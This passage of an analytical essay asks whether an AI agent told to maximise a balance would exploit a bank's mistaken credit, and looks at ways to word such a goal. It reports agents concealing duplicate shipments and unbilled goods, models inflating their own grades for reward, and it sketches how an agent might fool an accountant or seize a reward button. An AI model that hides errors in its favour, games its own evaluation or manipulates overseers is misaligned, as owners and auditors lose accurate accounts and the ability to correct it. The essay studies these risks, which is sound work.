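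An agent could still look for a flaw in the simulation and exploit it. To do that, it would have to think of the balance as a variable in a program, which some of these models clearly could. The absence of such attempts suggests that telling a model to maximise a balance isn't enough to make it look for ways to gain access to the ledger. But we can infer little from this about what the same model would do if it already had write access to the accounts, as an agent doing a firm's book-keeping might.

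In one early run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet disputed a ledger entry. It wrongly believed that its orders had arrived, failed to stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the $2 daily fee kept appearing on its account, it tried to contact the FBI. The fee was valid, so Sonnet was wrong about what it owed, but it tried to get the entry corrected by appealing to an authority and did not try to change the number itself.

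Two findings from September 2026 are closer to the case of the mistaken million, because somebody else made the error and the agent gains if it stays silent. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 received duplicate shipments and wrote in its notes, as a policy, that it should hide them. If a supplier delivers $200 of drinks and forgets to take the payment, the agent's bank balance is $200 higher than it should be, just as if the bank had credited $200 by mistake.

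At least two capable models, scored on a final balance, did not report errors in their favour. They could plausibly do the same with a bank error, though the cases differ. The agent can sell extra drinks, whereas the bank may reverse a mistaken credit before it is any use. A model might also regard a forgotten invoice as the supplier's problem but think it should report an unexplained million dollars.

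### Does a trained agent have one particular balance in mind?

An agent that doesn't report a million credited to an account by mistake might want the number in the account, the things the money could buy, or a good mark from whoever reads the account. Ordinary training may not determine which of these it wants.

Suppose developers train a model on thousands of simulated shops in which every entry is sound. When a shop does well, its stored balance rises. So does the amount it could spend, and so does the approval of the person who owns it. Let *S* be the stored balance and *P* the payable balance, and imagine that the trained model values some mixture of the two:

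*wS* + (1 − *w*)*P*

Here *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. In every training run *S* equals *P*, so the mixture has the same total for any *w*. Models with *w* at 0 and *w* at 1 would behave identically and earn identical rewards, so training could not favour either.

On day 4 of the $500 account, *S* is $1,000,580 and *P* is $580, so the mixture is $580 plus a million times *w*. If *w* is just one-twentieth, the clerk's error adds $50,000 to the mixture, as much as 2,500 days of honest trade. No real model has a goal this tidy, but the formula shows how a small, invisible difference in what a model learned can become a very large difference in what it pursues.

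Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's example of a means treated as an end has the same structure, except that the mistake is in the designer's objective. With the trained shopkeeper, the mistake could arise even if the objective were flawless, because the training runs never included a case in which pursuing the means and pursuing the end required different actions.

Steven Byrnes has a more basic doubt about whether anyone can simply give an AI a utility function. The theoretical agents that accept or reject a false credit have a goal that somebody wrote down. A trained system instead forms its own concepts as it learns, and its goals attach to whichever concepts training happened to strengthen. It may have several overlapping concepts of a balance, as Hibbard's agent might, or only a concept like "the shop is doing well", which has no exact counterpart in any ledger.

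If Byrnes is right, there may be no fact about which balance an agent wants until the balances diverge, and what it wants then might depend on details such as how the app describes the credit. The same model could treat the million as a windfall in one conversation and as an obvious error in another.

There is a reasonable case for optimism, though, because language models learn from human writing, including a good deal about bank errors, before anyone trains them to run shops. Nearly everyone who says "my balance" would agree that a clerk's mistake doesn't make them rich. A model given the phrase in its prompt probably uses it in the same sense. If so, the goal's meaning comes mostly from ordinary language and depends less on the shop training.

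The vending tests support about half of this. The models evidently understood the norms. Fable 5 knew that price-fixing was illegal, and Grok 4.7 is unlikely to have made a policy of hiding duplicate shipments if it thought it was entitled to them. But they sometimes acted against those norms when doing so could increase the balance. An agent that knows a credit is a mistake may therefore still not treat it as one.

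A simulated dollar can't buy anything outside the simulation, so the balance would be worthless to a model that was pursuing real purchasing power and recognised the shop as a test. Fable 5.2 recognised that its shop was a test but kept running it, though not very well. This seems to rule out real purchasing power as its motive on that occasion. It may have been pursuing a high number or a good test result, or simply obeying the prompt.

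#### When training rewards the measure itself

In ordinary shop training, the measure and the achievement go together, but developers can separate them on purpose to see which one a model follows. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, an experiment from November 2025, did this with grades instead of money. Two language models did three tasks, one of which was writing summaries, and graded their own answers. In one arrangement these grades determined the models' rewards, and in another they had no effect on the rewards.

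When the grades determined the reward, the models gave themselves much higher grades without getting more accurate. The inflation was worst on summaries, where a correct answer is hard to define exactly. The models inflated their grades far less when the grades had no effect on the reward.

An agent that grades its own work is a bit like one that keeps its own ledger, and an inflated grade is a bit like an unbacked entry. The experiment suggests that a model will learn to write such entries if training rewards them, and that the problem shrinks when someone else determines the reward, as the simulated bank does in the vending tests. But it doesn't show that the models had acquired a goal about grades. Alex Turner's account of training implies that reward would strengthen a habit of generous marking whether or not the model cared about marks, and the results would look the same in both cases.

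The experiment also doesn't cover the case where somebody else keeps the ledger and it is wrong through no fault of the agent. A vending test could cover this with little extra work. Partway through the year, the simulated bank would mistakenly add a million to the agent's balance, then write some days later to say it was looking into an error.

| If the agent wants | What it would do about the million |
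|---|---|
| A high final number in the bank's ledger | Say nothing, and try to delay the correction until the year ends |
| Money it can rightfully spend | Ask the bank, and leave the million alone in the meantime |
| The owner's approval | Tell the owner |
| A good result in the test | Whatever it thinks the testers are looking for |

The last row is the hardest to interpret. A model that recognises the test, as Fable 5.2 did, could well decide that the million is a test of its honesty and report it promptly for that reason alone. An honest report would then look the same under any of the last three goals. Silence would be more informative, especially if the model then argued with the bank.

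## Can a balance goal be written so that unbacked entries do not count?

An owner whose agent kept quiet about the mistaken million might blame the instruction and try to write a better one. Steven Byrnes's billion-dollar offer in *Reward button alignment* has more safeguards than any of the vending prompts. Byrnes presses the AI's reward button only if he can withdraw the money and a year of checks then turns up no law-breaking or other "funny business". He alone decides what counts as funny business, and the AI should ask in advance if it is unsure.

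### Withdrawal, delay and judgement

Requiring a withdrawal excludes entries that the bank can't or won't pay. A faulty app's balance would fail this test. So would most of Bithumb's 620,000 mistaken bitcoins, since the exchange had only about 46,000 to send. But a bank sometimes pays what it doesn't owe. A large bank that hadn't noticed its clerk's error could easily pay out the million on day 5. It would also pay out borrowed or stolen money. The owner must also say where the withdrawn money should go, because a transfer to another bank creates an entry in another ledger.

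The delay gives other people time to object. Byrnes expects a year to be long enough for the police or a public outcry to expose subtle problems. For the $500 account, two days would have been enough. But no delay helps if nobody notices the error, and whether a delay applies depends on what triggers it. DAXA (2025), the industry body for South Korea's crypto exchanges, announced a standard delay to stop phone fraudsters from turning stolen money into crypto. Customers can't withdraw any crypto for 72 hours after their first cash deposit. After each later deposit, they can't withdraw crypto worth that amount for 24 hours. A promotional prize isn't a deposit, so this rule might not have delayed Bithumb's winners.

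A human judge can catch what the other two conditions miss, such as a loan, a theft or an error the bank never found. Byrnes thinks competent lawyers and accountants could do this with fairly basic checks and no special skill at overseeing AI. The instruction then doesn't have to define an unbacked entry, because the judge can recognise one, but the reward depends on the judge's opinion.

Byrnes himself calls reward buttons a terrible plan. He thinks the scheme produces useful work only until the AI can manipulate the person into pressing the button or seize control some other way. He concedes that an AI able to make $1 billion on its own could probably already do this unless someone had taken precautions, so he suggests that skeptical readers imagine a smaller project, such as a successful app.

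### Subtracting what the shop owes

An owner could ask for net worth instead of cash. On day 4 the shop has $1,000,580 and must give back $1,000,000, so its net worth is $580. Subtracting debts also removes the gain from the last-afternoon loan, the refund the agent never sends and the supplier who forgot to charge. *AutoVend*'s "net assets" add cash and stock, so they would need to subtract debts too.

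On day 4, however, no ledger shows the million as a debt. The bank's books show the bank owing money to the shop. Somebody has to realise that the credit is a mistake before they can enter the matching debt, so the subtraction works only after that. The goal also now refers to a list of debts, which is harder to check than a list of assets because an agent is willing to show its owner every asset but gains from leaving out a debt.

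Regulators have met this problem with crypto companies, some of which publish "proof of reserve" reports, for which an outside firm checks that they have the coins they claim. PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), written by staff at the US audit regulator, calls such reports "inherently limited". In a passage that Accounting Today quotes, the staff explained that a company could borrow coins for the day of the check without investors knowing. An exchange that owes its customers 1,000 bitcoins but has only 900 could borrow 100 overnight and appear sound.

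### Comparing the ledger with real holdings

Besides five-minute checks, the FSC's plan after Bithumb's error included an automatic halt to trading when an exchange's ledger and wallets differ by a large amount, and a monthly check by outside accountants. *'비트코인 오지급' 막는다…5대 거래소 잔고대사 모두 '5분 이내'로 축소* (임, 2026) reported that by October all five main exchanges were comparing their ledgers and wallets at least every five minutes. Upbit had done so since 2022. Bithumb began in May and now checks every two minutes, while GOPAX started only on 26 August, well after the May target.

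The requirement began as industry self-regulation, according to 경향신문's *가상자산거래소 장부점검 ‘24시간→5분마다’...빗썸 오지급 사태 후속조치*, and the government intends to include it in a new digital assets law. That law was still a draft on 3 December 2026, judging by Altcoinlog's *South Korea starts reporting crypto transfers abroad to central bank* (2026).

A check every five minutes would have found the extra bitcoins at Bithumb by about 7:05 p.m., half an hour before the company began to block trading. But the check compares only totals, so it would miss a mistaken credit small enough for the exchange's own spare coins to cover, or the right amount credited to the wrong customer.

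The ledger and wallets can also disagree when nothing is wrong, because coins take different times to move and customers keep trading during the check, as 채 explained in *업비트만 웃고 나머진 비상…5분 잔고대조 의무화 후폭풍*. An industry source in the article warned that systems could halt trading by mistake. An exchange can avoid false alarms by ignoring small differences, but it will then miss small errors too.

Loans back most of an ordinary bank's deposits, so there is no pile of coins to count. An owner who used this remedy for the $500 account would have to rely on the bank's internal controls or compare the bank's ledger with the shop's own sales book. The comparison is probably better because it would show $20 of sales on day 4 against a rise of $1,000,020 in the balance, though it also creates a reason to falsify the sales book.

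### Averages and medians

Averaging a balance over a run spreads out a clerk's error but does not remove it. Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee consultative document G-SIBs revised assessment framework* (2024) explains that the Basel Committee expected daily averages to eliminate banks' incentive to shrink for the reporting date. That may be true of a bank that can cut its figures by a fifth for a week, but a clerk's error can multiply a balance by 2,000. If an error added $1 million to a balance for two days, the run would have to last at least 100,000 days, or about 274 years, for the error to raise the average by no more than $20.

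The median does much better than the average. The median of the ten closing balances (the midpoint of the middle two) is $610 for the honest account and $650 for the account with the reversed million, whose average is $200,610. However, an unbacked entry that lasts for more than half the run counts almost in full. The median also ignores real losses if they are brief. The honest shop could have had an empty account on each of its first four days and still scored $610.

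### Taking the reward back

The SEC's *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation*, a guide from the US securities regulator, explains that US companies listed on a stock exchange must recover bonuses they paid based on wrong accounts. If a company has to restate its accounts, it works out what each executive would have received under the corrected figures and recovers the difference, going back three financial years. An executive who got $300,000 but should have got $200,000 owes $100,000, calculated before tax. The company can't insure executives against the loss, and it can choose not to recover the money in only a few cases, such as when the legal costs would exceed the amount owed.

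The rule applies whether the error came from fraud or an innocent mistake, so it would suit an agent that had no part in the clerk's error. It excludes any false entry that somebody finds and corrects in time. Recoveries have been rare so far. National Law Review's *SEC Compensation Recovery Rule* (2026) counts 235 companies that disclosed error corrections in 2025, and 8 cases in which companies invoked their recovery policies, up from 2 the year before. Many corrections don't affect anybody's bonus, so the low number of recoveries doesn't necessarily mean that enforcement is weak.

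There is better evidence on how executives react. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, compared 236 companies that had adopted such policies voluntarily with 236 similar companies that had not. After adoption, executives manipulated the accounts less but made more real decisions that raised short-term earnings, such as cutting research, and the total amount of manipulation did not fall. Companies that made more of these decisions had higher profits and share returns for a while, but the advantage was gone after three years. The shift came mainly from companies under strong pressure to meet earnings targets. Matching can't remove every difference between the two groups, but the pattern is plausible because regulators and auditors rarely object to a smaller research budget. In the two-period model of *Clawbacks and Earnings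 Management*, a stronger recovery rule can even lead to manipulation where a weak one led to none.

A shop agent could respond in the same way. Instead of inventing sales, it would stop buying stock shortly before the reading. Every entry would be genuine, so none would need to be restated.

It's also less clear what an owner would take back from an AI. Lowering a score is easy, but if developers have already used it in training, the model has changed, and they might have to go back to an earlier copy. For three years, an agent that cares about the reward it ends up keeping would also have a reason to prevent a restatement. *Clawback enforcement heterogeneity and the horizon of executive pay* cites research in which powerful human managers resist restatements or go to court.

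### Counting only certain kinds of income

The owner could count only money from listed kinds of transaction, such as sales to customers. The clerk's million didn't come from a sale, so it wouldn't count, even if the bank never reverses it. Loans and gifts wouldn't count either.

The FSC required something similar for payments that staff enter by hand. Exchanges must make them from separate accounts, and software must block any payment whose unit or quantity differs from the plan. Bithumb's plan was in won, so this check would have stopped the bitcoins before they reached anyone's balance. A bill introduced in November 2026 would test the origin of incoming transfers. An exchange that couldn't verify the sender's information could delay the credit or return the coins, according to Coin Insider's *South Korea Proposes New Crypto Wallet Ownership Checks for Exchanges*. Parliament has yet to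 review the bill.

If a goal counts only money from listed sources, somebody has to label where each entry came from, and those labels can be wrong. The list must cover costs as well as income, because an agent scored only on sales could do well by buying cans for $1 and selling them for 50 cents. Any list will also leave out some legitimate income that the owner didn't foresee.

### Tokens that an edited record can't forge

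In Nick Bostrom's proposal, which *Reward button alignment* quotes at length, the designers generate a set of secret numbers, each the key to a cipher, before they build the AI, and give it the goal of receiving them. The proposal uses no record of reward, so an agent that typed "1,000 tokens received" into a database would gain nothing, because it wants the numbers themselves. People store the numbers securely, hand them out steadily while the AI cooperates, and destroy them if it tries to seize them.

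Bostrom also limits how much the tokens can be worth. The first token gives the AI 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the second gives 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose a rebellion has a 2% chance of failure, and the AI gets every token if it succeeds and none if it fails. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.98. If the AI cooperates, the chance of losing the next token is below 1%, so the expected utility from that token alone is more than 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. An agent that always takes the better option would therefore cooperate, even though the difference is tiny.

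The weak point for a balance goal is the person who hands out the tokens. If that person relies on the balance shown in the bank's app, the agent will get its tokens for the clerk's million. The secret numbers prevent forged tokens, but not false evidence that the agent has earned them. Bostrom acknowledged that the scheme assumes people can tell whether the AI's results are good for them, and that the AI might not trust them to deliver the reward. Byrnes expects that training could produce an AI that wants such tokens, but thinks they are only marginally better than a button on a wall.

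### A combined wording

Several of these remedies fit together in one instruction for the $500 account:

> Make this figure as high as you can: the opening $500, plus what customers pay for goods they receive, minus every cost of the business, including unbilled costs. Count a payment only if the bank will pay it out and nobody can still lawfully take it back. An accountant you did not choose will calculate the figure a year after day 10. If you are unsure whether something counts, ask first.

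The wording subtracts costs instead of debts to avoid counting the same money twice. Suppose the million was still in the account at the reading. If the accountant left it out because it wasn't a sale, and then subtracted it as a debt, an innocent shop would score −$999,300. The wording doesn't need an average, because it never uses the balance on any one day. It doesn't need a rule for taking rewards back either, as long as the owner waits a year before rewarding anything.

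| What happens | Bank balance on day 10 | Combined wording |
|---|---|---|
| Honest trade only | $700 | $700 |
| The million appears on day 4 and the bank reverses it on day 6 | $700 | $700 |
| The million appears on day 10 and the bank reverses it on day 12 | $1,000,700 | $700 |
| The million appears on day 4 and the bank never notices | $1,000,700 | $700 |
| The shop borrows $1,000 on day 10 | $1,700 | $700, minus any interest |
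| The shop owes a customer a $50 refund | $700 | $650 |
| A neighbour pays $300 to have the machine moved | $1,000 | $700 |

An agent with this goal gains nothing from just having the million, so it has little reason to prevent the reversal. This improves on every goal in the earlier tables. The last row shows the opposite mistake, because the neighbour's $300 is honest income but does not count. The owner can fix that when the agent asks, but this means having to answer questions.

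The shop can still use the mistaken million as an interest-free loan. If it spends $1,000 of the money on drinks on day 4 and sells them for $1,500 before the bank corrects the error, the $500 profit counts because it comes from real sales. An owner could forbid this too, but the agent would then need to know which dollars paid for which drinks.

### The cheapest way around it

An agent that wanted a high figure without earning it would now leave the bank's ledger alone and look for transactions that resemble sales, or costs that nobody records. It could send money out of the business under another description and have it come back as a customer's payment. Proper accounts would count the outgoing payment as a cost that cancels the apparent sale, so this works only if the accountant misses that payment. It may be easier still to shift a cost to somebody who never charges the business for it.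 For example, if the neighbours clear up the litter around the machine, the shop's profit is higher even though its records are accurate.

The more a false claim could add, the more thorough the accountant must be. Suppose the honest figure is $700, and the accountant sets the score to zero on finding any false claim. Adding a false $70 lowers the expected score if the accountant finds more than about 9% of such claims. For a false $1,000,000 to lower it, the accountant would have to find more than 99.93%, which is more reliable than any auditor.

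But if the owner caps the score at $1,000, finding just over 30% is enough for a claim of any size. A cap may therefore help more than another clause in the definition, and Bostrom's tokens in effect have one too. The drawback is that the agent has no reason to earn more than $1,000 and might spend its surplus on making sure of what it has.

### How far audit and law can support a rough definition

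There is a good case that a rough definition is enough. Businesses have long worked towards "profit" without a definition that covers everything, because accountants and courts deal with the cases nobody foresaw. The law on failed brokerages gave no obvious answer for Madoff's customers, but judges still arrived at one. Tim Tyler similarly defended approximate measures of wealth in the 2008 argument about dollars and oil. Imperfect checks can also be enough if they make honest trade the better bet, which is easy when the sums are small and the agent can earn most of them anyway. Byrnes relies on the same institutions for his year of checks, and expects them to work for a while.

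The opposing view is that audit and law work only on agents that can't influence them. If an agent can deceive the accountant, pressure a court or take control of the bank that issues the balance, a better definition gives little protection. It may even give the agent more to manipulate, because the plain instruction referred to one number in one ledger, while the combined wording depends on receipts, bills, a bank's willingness to pay, the law on reversals and an accountant's opinion.

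Executives' pay gives some support to both sides. Rules on recovering bonuses reduced false accounting, but executives under those rules found other ways to meet their targets, and the most powerful could contest the correction itself. The rules can also change. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to reduce what companies disclose about recoveries and to remove the boxes that flag accounting errors on the covers of annual reports, according to National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of Executive Compensation Disclosure Rules*. The proposal isn't final, and it concerns disclosure, so companies would presumably still have to recover the money, but outsiders would find it harder to see how often they do.

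The two views are compatible, since one describes weak agents and the other describes strong ones. The practical disagreement is about when a weak agent becomes a strong one, which may happen earlier than the talk of courts and central banks suggests. A shop agent that keeps the sales book already influences the audit, because the accountant reads what the agent wrote. The owner can remove most of that influence by taking the sales figures directly from the machine and the card processor, provided the agent can't get into either system.
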